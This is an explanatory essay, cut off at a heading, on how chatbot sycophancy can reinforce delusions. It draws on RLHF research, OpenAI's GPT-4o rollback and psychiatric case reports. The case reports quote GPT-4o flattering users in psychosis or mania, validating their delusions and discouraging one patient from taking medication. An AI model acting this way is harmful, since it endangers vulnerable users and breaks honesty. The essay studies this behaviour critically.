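# Distinguishing chatbot-reinforced delusion from ordinary persuasion and motivated reasoning

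## Three ways a chatbot conversation can end in a false belief

Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations sure of something false, such as that they live in a computer simulation or have found a formula that will break the internet. Journalists and psychiatrists have mostly discussed such cases as mental illness. But chatbots also persuade people of false things in the way a salesman might, and some people use a chatbot to support a belief they already badly wanted to hold. The three can look identical from the outside, because the person ends up asserting the same thing with the same confidence.

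### How a chatbot comes to agree too much

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, describes as an enormous statistical engine for predicting the next most likely word. Developers first train the model on a vast library of text. It can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but that does not make it a useful assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI describes its own procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. It then undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals track several things, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

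Training a chatbot to give replies people like is troublesome. Developers commonly show a rater two replies and ask which is better, and a second model learns from many such choices to predict which replies raters will prefer. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the second model scores those replies higher and the chatbot learns to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

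Training can amplify a small preference for agreement, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how. In an idealised version of the training, the finished model multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores. As an invented example, suppose a user states a false belief that the model would agree with 20% of the time before this training, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correcting reply. The trained model agrees about 40% of the time with β at 1 and about 65% with β at 2, although the raters' preferences are the same in both cases. A model that almost never endorsed the falsehood before training has very little agreement to amplify.

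How strongly raters prefer validating replies is less clear than usually suggested. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the replies in three public collections of human preferences. Raters picked the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, but the margins were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three collections. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. However, when users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while raters in another collection slightly favoured the less validating one. These results don't contradict the algebra, since even a weak preference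 is enough if training optimises for it strongly. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the ratings without training a model on them, so how much sycophancy comes from human raters remains an open question.

The same researchers looked at two other sources of inappropriate agreement. The first was training in which an AI model does the scoring. When the researchers had a model write scoring rules for "supportiveness", the rules rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised replies that challenged them. Training a small model on rules of this kind raised its inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with rules that stressed the opposite values, though the researchers had picked the twenty values in the test because they seemed likely to show an effect. The second source, personal context, had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly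 before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models, with a rise of 0.3 points for one model and 21.4 for another. The profiles described synthetic people, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to such context, not how often real users meet the problem, but many chatbots do carry notes about their users from one conversation to the next. Even with no profile, the models endorsed claims they should have challenged in 34% of cases where the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% where the user seemed open to it.

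The word "inappropriate" matters in these results because a chatbot that agrees with a true claim or respects a real preference is working as it should. Counting every agreement as sycophancy would make an accurate chatbot look sycophantic whenever its users were right.

### From a 2023 warning to the reports of 2025

The worry that chatbots might reinforce delusions came before the known cases. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial on the subject in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He had been trying out ChatGPT, and he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. As Dolan summarises the argument, a chatbot seems alive while its user knows it is a machine, and this conflict might trigger psychosis, a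 loss of contact with shared reality, in a predisposed person. Replies that confirmed far-fetched ideas would make this more likely. Østergaard had no verified cases, so he imagined some, including a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who has devised a climate plan to save the planet.

Real accounts began to accumulate in the spring of 2025. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in their *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, treat those emails as one of the first signs of trouble. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT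 users. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the update felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it.

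Withdrawing the April update had a limited effect, because the company went back to a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. Altman publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates, not just the April one. The April update was in general use for about four days, so it cannot account for most of what newspapers and magazines later described.

In Klee (2025), *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, published by *Rolling Stone* on 4 May, a teacher says that her partner of seven years started using ChatGPT to organise his day and within four or five weeks trusted it more than he trusted her (passage reproduced in FlowingData, 2025). He cried as he read her its messages, which called him a "spiral starchild". Given the date of the article, his attachment must have begun before the April update. In June the *New York Times*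 reported on Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. According to the reprint in The Star, *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice until May, when he asked it about the theory that we live in a simulation. ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. He had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality (extract in Longreads, 2025). At the worst point, Dolan reports, he was talking to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day.

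Monthly views of Østergaard's editorial, which had predicted cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion, rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. By August, posts about such cases were spreading widely on social media under the name "AI psychosis", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025). The term is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis. Østergaard published a second editorial that month, calling for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and controlled experiments. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" chatbots played a causal part, but that his personal opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it.

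Also in August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, a model that validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI had examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused these signs, and it includes people who were ill before they used it.

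### Ana, Ben and Carla

All of these reports concern people in crisis, but people who aren't ill can also come away from a chatbot conversation with a false belief. Three hypothetical people have each spent weeks talking to a chatbot about the stock market, and each is now mistakenly sure they can predict it.

Ana has barely slept for a week. She believes that share prices carry messages meant for her, and when she types in the day's closing figures, the chatbot finds the patterns she asks for and calls them remarkable. A chart of her failed predictions doesn't change her mind, because she takes the failures as messages too. Her belief looks like a delusion, which is a belief held with fixed conviction despite strong contrary evidence and not explained by the person's culture, though psychiatrists dispute the exact definition. It may have begun before she started talking to the chatbot. Karthik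 Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of an episode already under way, or may worsen one that was coming anyway.

Ben sleeps well and had no opinion about forecasting until he visited the website of a company that had set up its chatbot to sell a trading course. Over several evenings, the chatbot convinced him by meeting each of his doubts with a fluent answer and a selection of winning trades. This is persuasion, which means changing someone's belief through communication aimed at a conclusion the persuader has chosen. Ben reasoned about what he was shown, and a fair record of the course's results would probably change his mind again.

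Motivated reasoning means seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. Carla is in debt and wants to believe she can predict the market, because then she could pay off what she owes. She asks the chatbot why her method works, which famous investors have used something like it, and what explains last Tuesday's success, but she never asks how often it fails. Nobody set out to convince her, and she does most of the motivated reasoning herself through her choice of questions.

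What helps one of them may do little for another. Ana needs sleep and a doctor soon. A better argument about markets is unlikely to persuade her, and humouring her is unlikely to help either. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) describes sound treatment as support combined with gentle confrontation, and regards going along with a delusion as clinically inappropriate. Ben needs to know who was paying for the conversation and to see the trades that the chatbot left out. Carla could find the contrary evidence in a minute if she asked for it, but she might do better with help for the debt that makes it so hard for her to ask.

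The faults in the product also differ. Ana's chatbot failed to detect, over days of messages, that she was becoming unwell. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped to test GPT-5, found it much better than its predecessor but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still could not detect harmful patterns across many exchanges. In Carla's case, every answer may have been true, and the fault lies in what the answers omitted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list the omission of relevant concerns as a form of sycophancy.

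Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false stance that the user's message conveys, either outright or through the way a question is framed. Carla's questions convey such a stance, but Ben arrived without one, so his chatbot had nothing to agree with and was not sycophantic. It could pass a strict test for sycophancy and still keep selling him the course. The fault in his case lies with the company's instructions and whatever rules allowed them.

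For the same reason, a single count of people whom chatbots have given false beliefs would be hard to use. Two chatbots might each leave 300 users wrongly sure that they can predict the market. If 250 of the first chatbot's 300 are like Ben, its developer could prevent most of the harm by refusing one commercial customer. If 250 of the second's are like Ana, its developer needs a way to recognise mania and psychosis in conversation, and some of the 250 would have fallen ill anyway. Neither developer could tell from the total what to do. They also couldn't tell whether a fix had worked, because a fall in cases like Carla's could offset a rise in cases like Ana's. OpenAI's 0.07% figure avoids this mixing by counting only possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it would leave out Ben and Carla.

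## What makes a belief a delusion

Ana's belief that share prices carry messages for her looks like a delusion, but it is hard to say exactly why. Most psychiatrists start from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual. It defines delusion in two places, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces both definitions. The glossary defines a delusion as a false belief, based on an incorrect inference about external reality, that a person holds on to despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. The belief must also be one that other members of the person's culture don't ordinarily accept. The chapter on psychotic disorders defines delusions more briefly as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", and doesn't require them to be false.

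Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, strongly influenced both accounts. In 1913 he listed three marks of a delusion: the person feels certain of it, no argument or experience corrects it (incorrigibility), and its content is impossible or false. Textbooks have repeated these marks ever since, but Jaspers meant them as rough guides and thought it "superficial and wrong" to describe a delusion as merely a false belief that nobody can correct.

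### Exceptions to every mark

Of the criteria for delusion, false or impossible content is the easiest to drop. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* gives the example of someone who finds proof in every trivial event that the authorities are watching, and who, by coincidence, really is being watched. The example suggests that a delusion can be true, because the person's reasons are as bad as they would have been without the surveillance. Requiring falsity also has practical dangers. *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, a case report from 2026, describes a woman whom several clinicians treated over six years for delusional jealousy, and who turned out to be right about her spouse. A delusion doesn't have to be far-fetched either, since some delusions are about unfaithful partners or hostile neighbours, which are common.

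People with delusions aren't always certain of them. *Meeting on a Level Playing Field* (Schlimme, 2021) quotes a psychiatric patient who said of one conviction, "It's absolutely convincing, but I can't believe it." *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) cites a study of people with schizophrenia whose conviction varied even within a single day and tended to be lower when they were with other people.

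Delusions are not always incorrigible, either. LU, a hospital patient, was in tears because she believed she had died two weeks earlier. When two researchers asked how she had known her grandmother was dead, LU said her grandmother's eyes had been closed and her body hadn't moved. LU conceded that she herself was moving and talking, and became less sure she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have disappeared. It might have gone away anyway, as delusions often do, but her doubts began in the conversation.

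Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, credit Spitzer with the point that a delusion can lack any of Jaspers's three marks. Spitzer still thought a definition was possible. *On defining delusions* (1990) starts from certainty and incorrigibility, regardless of whether the content is right. LU and Schlimme's patient don't fit easily even under that definition. It seems better to treat the marks as doctors treat the signs of a syndrome, where several together justify the diagnosis and no single one is essential. The psychiatrists James Gilleen and Anthony David make this comparison in a passage that appears in Lisa Bortolotti's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Delusion* (2009).

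### Beliefs that other people share

The glossary definition exempts beliefs that a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts. Without the exemption, a psychiatrist could diagnose many religious people with delusions, since they hold their beliefs firmly and wouldn't give them up in response to contrary arguments. But it is unclear why the number of believers should matter. The exemption also rules out group delusions by definition, although psychiatrists have long described delusions that pass from one person to another.

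A belief isn't exempt just because it is religious. A churchgoer who believes that God hears prayers shares that belief with the rest of her church. If she also believes that God sends her orders through car number plates, the other members would probably be as alarmed as her doctor. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* summarises the view of the psychiatrist Andrew Sims, who recommended looking beyond the belief itself in such cases. Hallucinations or disordered thinking suggest a delusion, as does a decline in the person's life after the religious experience that resembles the decline seen in mental illness.

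Conspiracy beliefs can be just as implausible as delusions and just as hard to shift, yet many have enough followers to qualify for the exemption. Bortolotti's entry also compares how the two form and what effects they have. Some researchers think they form in similar ways, with mistrust of the authorities playing the role that a strange experience plays in delusion, but others see no need to assume that anything has gone wrong in a conspiracy believer's mind. The effects usually differ more clearly. Delusions tend to isolate people, whereas a conspiracy theory can bring them into a close-knit group, though there are exceptions on both sides. One person can also have both kinds of belief. For example, a man may share with thousands of others the belief that a secret cabal runs the government, but be alone in believing that it has put a transmitter in his tooth.

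A chatbot isn't a member of anyone's culture, so its agreement wouldn't exempt Ana's belief from counting as a delusion. But if she joined an online forum full of people who also believed they received messages from share prices, a psychiatrist might have to ask whether the forum was a subculture, even though her state of mind might not have changed at all.

### Overvalued ideas, superstitions and mistakes

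An overvalued idea is an understandable belief that comes to dominate a person's life without meeting the usual criteria for a delusion. The German psychiatrist Carl Wernicke introduced the concept in the late nineteenth century. According to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, the idea fits the person's existing values and experiences, and the person comes to see great sacrifices for it as worthwhile. For example, a man whose neighbour really did build a fence slightly over the boundary might sacrifice far more than the dispute warrants, spending ten years and all his savings on suing him.

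Psychiatrists disagree about how to distinguish an overvalued idea from a delusion. *Overvalued Ideas*, a 2026 review, describes people holding an overvalued idea less intensely than a delusion, while *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* requires that others in the person's culture share it. Consider a lone inventor who has left a job to work on a worthless formula but has some doubts about it. The doubts suggest an overvalued idea by the first criterion, but the belief fails the second because nobody else shares it. Chatbot users who believe they have made grand discoveries may often be similar cases, so it helps to record how strongly they hold the belief and who else shares it, instead of relying on either label.

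Superstitions are usually shared and do their holders little harm. A woman who won't sit in row 13 may admit that this is silly, and she still gets on the plane. People normally give up an ordinary mistake once they see good evidence, as Ben probably would with his belief in the trading course. These are differences of degree, and the DSM-5 warns that clinicians can find it difficult to tell a delusion from a strongly held idea.

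Psychosis, the loss of contact with shared reality, is broader than any of these because it can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought. Nielsen and Osler point out that the DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's equivalent, the ICD-11, usually leave the word undefined. An older edition of the DSM explained "psychotic" as a gross impairment in reality testing, the ability to tell one's own wishes and imaginings from the outside world. Some people with a delusion seem to reason normally about everything else. For example, after a brain injury, a man may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife but have no other unusual beliefs.

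### Two explanations of how delusions form

According to one explanation, aberrant salience, delusions begin with a feeling that ordinary things are significant. Flores describes the version that the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur published in 2003. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps the brain mark what deserves attention. In schizophrenia its regulation goes wrong, and things that should pass unnoticed seem important. The world feels tense and full of hidden meaning, and the delusion explains why. The result can resemble a case in Bortolotti's entry, in which a woman believed that a man was sending her proofs of his love through the licence plates of a certain state and the colour purple. The feeling returns each time the person looks around, so there always seems to be new evidence for the belief. Antipsychotic drugs act on dopamine, which may be how they weaken that apparent evidence.

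Two-factor theory begins with a narrower kind of strange experience and is most fully developed for the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close. Seeing a loved one's face normally produces an emotional response, measurable through skin conductance. People with Capgras delusion recognise the face but lack this response, so a loved one who looks the same feels unfamiliar. This experience is the first factor, and it suggests the idea of an impostor. But some people with the same kind of brain damage never adopt this belief, so the theory adds a second factor, a failure to reject the explanation that the experience suggests.

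Researchers disagree about where the patient's reasoning goes wrong. Max Coltheart and colleagues argued in 2010 that the impostor idea explains the missing feeling so well that adopting it is reasonable. In their view, the mistake is keeping the idea as evidence against it builds up. Ryan McKay objected in 2012 that the idea is too improbable to be reasonable even at the start. Suppose a husband puts the odds that an impostor has replaced his wife at one to a million, and the missing feeling is 1,000 times more likely if one has. Under Bayes's rule, he should multiply the odds by 1,000 to get one to 1,000, so he should still be almost sure that the woman is his wife. McKay argued that patients give too much weight to how well an idea fits their experience and too little to how unlikely it was beforehand.

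Another candidate for the second factor is a habit of jumping to conclusions. In the usual test, a researcher draws beads from one of two hidden jars, one with 80% of its beads in one colour and the other with 80% in a second colour. The participant says when they have seen enough to decide which jar it is, and people with delusions tend to decide after fewer beads than other people. However, a 2023 reanalysis cited in the *Open Encyclopedia* found that the link between this habit and delusion-like beliefs largely or wholly disappeared once the researchers removed careless participants. *The clinical significance of anomalous experience in the explanation of monothematic delusions* (Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett, 2021) examines the rival one-factor approach, in which the strange experience is the only abnormality. On that approach, ordinary differences in how people think could explain why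 only some of those with the experience become deluded.

Aberrant salience fits Ana better than the Capgras model does, because the prices have come to feel more meaningful to her. But if people normally reject bad explanations in a second step, her chatbot could interfere with that step by calling every pattern remarkable. This is a conjecture, since researchers developed both theories to explain delusions that had nothing to do with chatbots.

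### A changed sense of reality

Philosophers and psychiatrists in the phenomenological tradition, which studies the structure of experience, think these theories start too late. Nielsen and Osler argue that people normally take for granted that they share a world with others, and that psychosis disturbs this sense of a shared world before it produces any particular belief. Ana may have begun to feel as if the whole market were addressed to her. If someone persuaded her that one message was not meant for her, she would soon find another.

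Some first-hand accounts support this view. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, whom Flores quotes, once woke her husband to tell him that they were both dead. He gently answered that he thought she was alive, but she took this as only his opinion. But *Understanding delusions* argues that a delusion feels to the patient like any other strong personal belief, so no definition can rest on how it feels.

The change doesn't have to affect every part of a person's life. A long-term patient whom Schlimme calls Birgit Hase has heard voices and seen ghosts for many years, and has also worked full time as a nurse while bringing up two children alone. She and Schlimme speak of her two realities. She admits that she can't prove her beliefs about the one with the voices and ghosts, and jokes that "when I've kicked the bucket, then we'll check it out".

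Nielsen and Osler suggest that long conversations with a chatbot could cause a milder change, which they call existential drift. The user's sense of what is real becomes more private, but the user still feels in touch with a shared world because the chatbot answers as another person would. They don't think this always amounts to psychosis or involves a delusion. The proposal is theoretical and would be hard to test without a way to measure a person's sense of reality separately from their beliefs.

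### Different in kind or in degree?

A clinician should in principle be able to say whether someone has a delusion if delusions come from a distinct mechanism. But if they shade into ordinary irrational beliefs, any cut-off is partly a matter of convenience. In *Jaspers was right after all*, Jones, Delespaul and van Os (2003) took opposite sides on whether delusions are distinct from ordinary beliefs.

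Hugh Jones, a London psychiatrist, argued that delusions are a separate kind of belief. He compared them to a visual illusion in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring the lines doesn't change how they look, because the part of the mind that produces the illusion can't use the measurement. A delusion might be closed off from contrary evidence in a similar way. Jones accepted that many healthy people have odd beliefs, such as that ghosts exist, but argued that a different mechanism produces them.

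Philippe Delespaul and Jim van Os replied that delusion-like beliefs are common in the general population and are associated with the same risk factors as psychotic illness, including cannabis use and a family history of psychosis. They also cited a study in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which a substantial proportion of the children who had psychotic-like ideas at 11 had delusions as part of a psychotic disorder at 26. They found it more natural to describe this as movement along a scale than as a jump to a new kind of belief. But the Dunedin result doesn't settle which description is right, because a separate kind of illness can also have early warning signs.

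Bortolotti argues that delusions are continuous with ordinary irrational beliefs. Some philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs, because they fit badly with what else the person believes, resist evidence and don't always guide action. People with Capgras delusion, for instance, may be friendly towards the supposed impostor. Bortolotti answers that prejudices and superstitions have the same faults to a lesser degree and still count as beliefs. Delusions also often guide action. In one review of 260 people with Capgras delusion, 18% had attacked the person they took for an impostor. Bortolotti's later paper *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency* applies the word "delusional" both inside and outside the clinic. On this account, a listener calls a belief delusional when it seems implausible, unshakeable and central to the speaker's identity.

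The philosopher Dominic Murphy disagrees. In his view, psychiatrists diagnose a delusion when everyday psychology can no longer make sense of someone, whereas self-deception is easy to understand because people expect wishes to influence beliefs. Bortolotti and Matteo Mameli reply that even the impostor belief makes some sense as a poor explanation of a very strange experience. That may be true, but the experience more easily explains why the idea occurred to the patient than why the patient keeps believing it.

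Flores argues that people with delusions are able to respond to evidence, but that strange experiences, biases and a wish to keep the belief get in the way. Similarly, a runner who can cover 10 kilometres in under 40 minutes may fail to do so when tired or injured. This challenges an assumption shared by both sides of the argument over belief, that delusions don't respond to evidence. One woman who believed she was dead agreed that dead people don't normally feel their hearts beat, but concluded that her own case must be an exception. She understood the evidence and was trying to reconcile it with her belief. Others avoid evidence because they fear what it would do to their belief, which would make little sense if evidence couldn't affect it. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps the patient to test a belief, also reduces some patients' conviction, though its effects are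 mostly small to medium and it doesn't work at all for many delusions.

Flores anticipates the objection that this changes the subject, since other philosophers meant that people with delusions usually don't respond to evidence. She agrees that they usually don't, but replies that an ability to respond, which other factors can block, is a more promising way to connect belief with evidence. However, almost any failure to respond could then count as a blocked ability. Her cases do show that some people with delusions respond to some evidence, so it would be wrong to assume that Ana can't. Someone would have to present her with evidence to find out how much she would respond.

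### Grading Ana's belief

Clinicians can observe and grade several features of a belief without first settling whether delusions are a separate kind of belief. Delespaul and van Os list conviction, distress and preoccupation, and the psychologist Daniel Freeman adds interference with the person's social life. Clinicians can also grade evidence-responsiveness, which is how much a belief changes when its holder meets good evidence against it. None of these grades depends on whether the belief is true, and researchers have questionnaires for several of the features.

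Suppose a nurse assesses Ana at the end of her week without sleep. Ana says she is completely sure the prices carry messages, so her conviction is high. Her preoccupation is also high, because she thinks about little else from the moment the market opens. The nurse would have to ask about her distress, since being singled out might frighten or delight her. The lost sleep clearly shows impairment, which would be worse if she had also stopped working or seeing friends. Her evidence-responsiveness looks low, since the chart of her failed predictions didn't change her mind.

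These features may not improve together. After two weeks of treatment and proper sleep, Ana might be back at work and thinking about the messages for only a few minutes a day, yet still be fairly sure they were real. Her distress could rise as her conviction fell, because some people become depressed when they realise they have been ill. A single score for how deluded she was wouldn't show these separate changes.

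Whether Ana accepts the chart also depends on who shows it to her. Flores notes that therapy for delusions is unlikely to work unless the patient trusts the therapist. If Ana's brother had spent the week shouting at her to put the phone down and then showed her the chart, her refusal to accept it might reflect the quarrel more than her belief. The nurse should have someone Ana trusts show it to her again after Ana has slept.

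## What case reports and hospital records show

Ana is invented, but psychiatrists have started to publish accounts of real patients whose delusions involved a chatbot. There are still few of these accounts. Some are case reports, which follow one patient closely and may draw on the chat log. Others are record studies, in which researchers search a whole hospital system's notes for words like "ChatGPT". In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) refer to 35 clinical cases, but doctors have described far fewer individual patients in any detail, and the paper's 35 sources include opinion articles, reviews and a survey of 1,004 students.

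### A woman looking for her brother

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published one of the first of these reports. Their patient, Ms A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant, and the stimulant methylphenidate for her attention disorder. She had never had psychosis or mania (abnormally raised mood and energy, with racing thoughts and often very little sleep). She knew how large language models work but had never worked with a chatbot.

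Ms A started using GPT-4o when she was on call and, in her words, had a "36-hour sleep deficit". Some of her requests were mundane, but others concerned her brother, a software engineer who had been dead for three years. She wanted to find out if he had left an AI copy of himself for her to discover. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

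A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast, and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and talked to it at length about their relationship. Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep while travelling by air, and the delusion about her brother returned, along with a new belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time she recovered in three days, again on cariprazine.

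By the second episode GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and Ms A found it "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues judge that her delusions came back largely without its encouragement, and they accept that this supports a coincidental role for chatbots. The stimulant and the lost sleep were present both times, while a strongly encouraging chatbot was present only once. However, the relapse doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first episode, because a relapse may take less to trigger and she already had the idea of a digital brother. Having read the earlier logs, Pierre and colleagues are sure that the chatbot helped the delusions to form. Their reading of the conversation is fair, but one case can't show what two sleepless nights on a stimulant would have done without the chatbot.

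### Mania after mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine

Drugs complicate the next case much more. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, a liquid preparation of psilocybin (the hallucinogen in the mushrooms), about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. He slept about five hours over six nights and talked intensively to GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". After a week his partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI.

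The doctors offered him the antipsychotic olanzapine, but he declined it, citing advice from the chatbot. They detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and the staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Two weeks later he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. He then spent six weeks in a private hospital. He was still mildly manic when he arrived and again refused olanzapine, but he recovered. Over the same period he also stopped taking drugs, caught up on sleep and had therapy, so it is impossible to say how much giving up ChatGPT helped. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The man had also been through gambling debts, stress at work and a parent's death.

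The man gave his doctors a transcript, so the case is good evidence of what a chatbot may write to a person who is manic, though it is weak evidence that a chatbot can cause mania. When he asked if he had "completed life", ChatGPT wrote that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked about becoming a billionaire by sharing his insights, it wrote that he had "a billion-pound brain". It gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, recommended supplements, and suggested how to brand and promote his revelations.

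The replies about his illness were probably the most harmful. He asked what mania was, apparently after he had reached the hospital. ChatGPT answered that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". By this reasoning, any doubt he expressed about his sanity would count as proof that he was sane. When he asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT said that his "inner awakening" could look like mania to people without the full context.

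Shah and Morrin found no sign in the transcript that he had asked for such support, though he might have done so in another chat. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. One attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that a chatbot could have answered differently than GPT-4o did.

### A student with no psychiatric history

A Danish case is harder to explain without the chatbot. The patient was a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. Østergaard, who had imagined such cases in his 2023 editorial, described this one in August 2026 with the psychiatrist who had treated the man.

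The student had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks and for his master's thesis. About three months before going to hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The reply impressed him so much that he began using ChatGPT far more often. Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd", with roots in a force as old as the universe. Just after the United States imposed tariffs in April 2025, he thought the movement could protect Europe by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas, connected them to events in the news, and urged him to keep them secret from people who didn't understand him.

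His family first noticed a change eight weeks before his admission, when he was elated and unusually talkative on a trip. In the last few days before admission, he wandered the grounds of the national parliament for two days until the security service asked him to leave, then contacted several politicians to offer his help. He agreed to enter a psychiatric ward but became very agitated that night, and the staff detained him and injected him with a sedative against his will. He left on the fifth day with a prescription for olanzapine, which he never took. Three weeks later he no longer had delusions, and after seven months he was well and working full time.

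He had mentioned ChatGPT on arrival, but nobody asked him more about it. The connection was discovered about six months later, when he read a newspaper article whose author had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the whole chat log. The log made the grandiosity of his beliefs much clearer, and the psychiatrist settled on a diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

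The patient is certain that none of this would have happened without ChatGPT. The two psychiatrists fully agree, though they acknowledge that they can't know how he would have fared without it. Their agreement seems too confident, because he was also under strain from his thesis, a foot injury that kept him from exercising, serious illness in both parents and the terminal illness of another relative. A first manic episode also often comes in early adulthood, even in people with no known family history of mental illness. His recovery doesn't settle whether he would have become ill without ChatGPT. The staff saw his symptoms ease while ChatGPT was still confirming his beliefs, which might suggest that the episode was running its own course, but he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out.

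Seven months is also too short to rule out bipolar disorder, in which episodes of mania and depression can be years apart. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital after a week without sleep, with grandiose delusions and hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot, the first sent three months earlier. She probably also had a viral infection, was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and had relatives with mood disorders. Her mania cleared within three weeks on olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after arriving at hospital, she became depressed, and her final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder. Aquilina presents the case as "AI-associated psychosis", but without the later depression, the girl's doctors would have had much less reason to suspect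 bipolar disorder, which might have begun without the chatbot.

### Who introduced each idea

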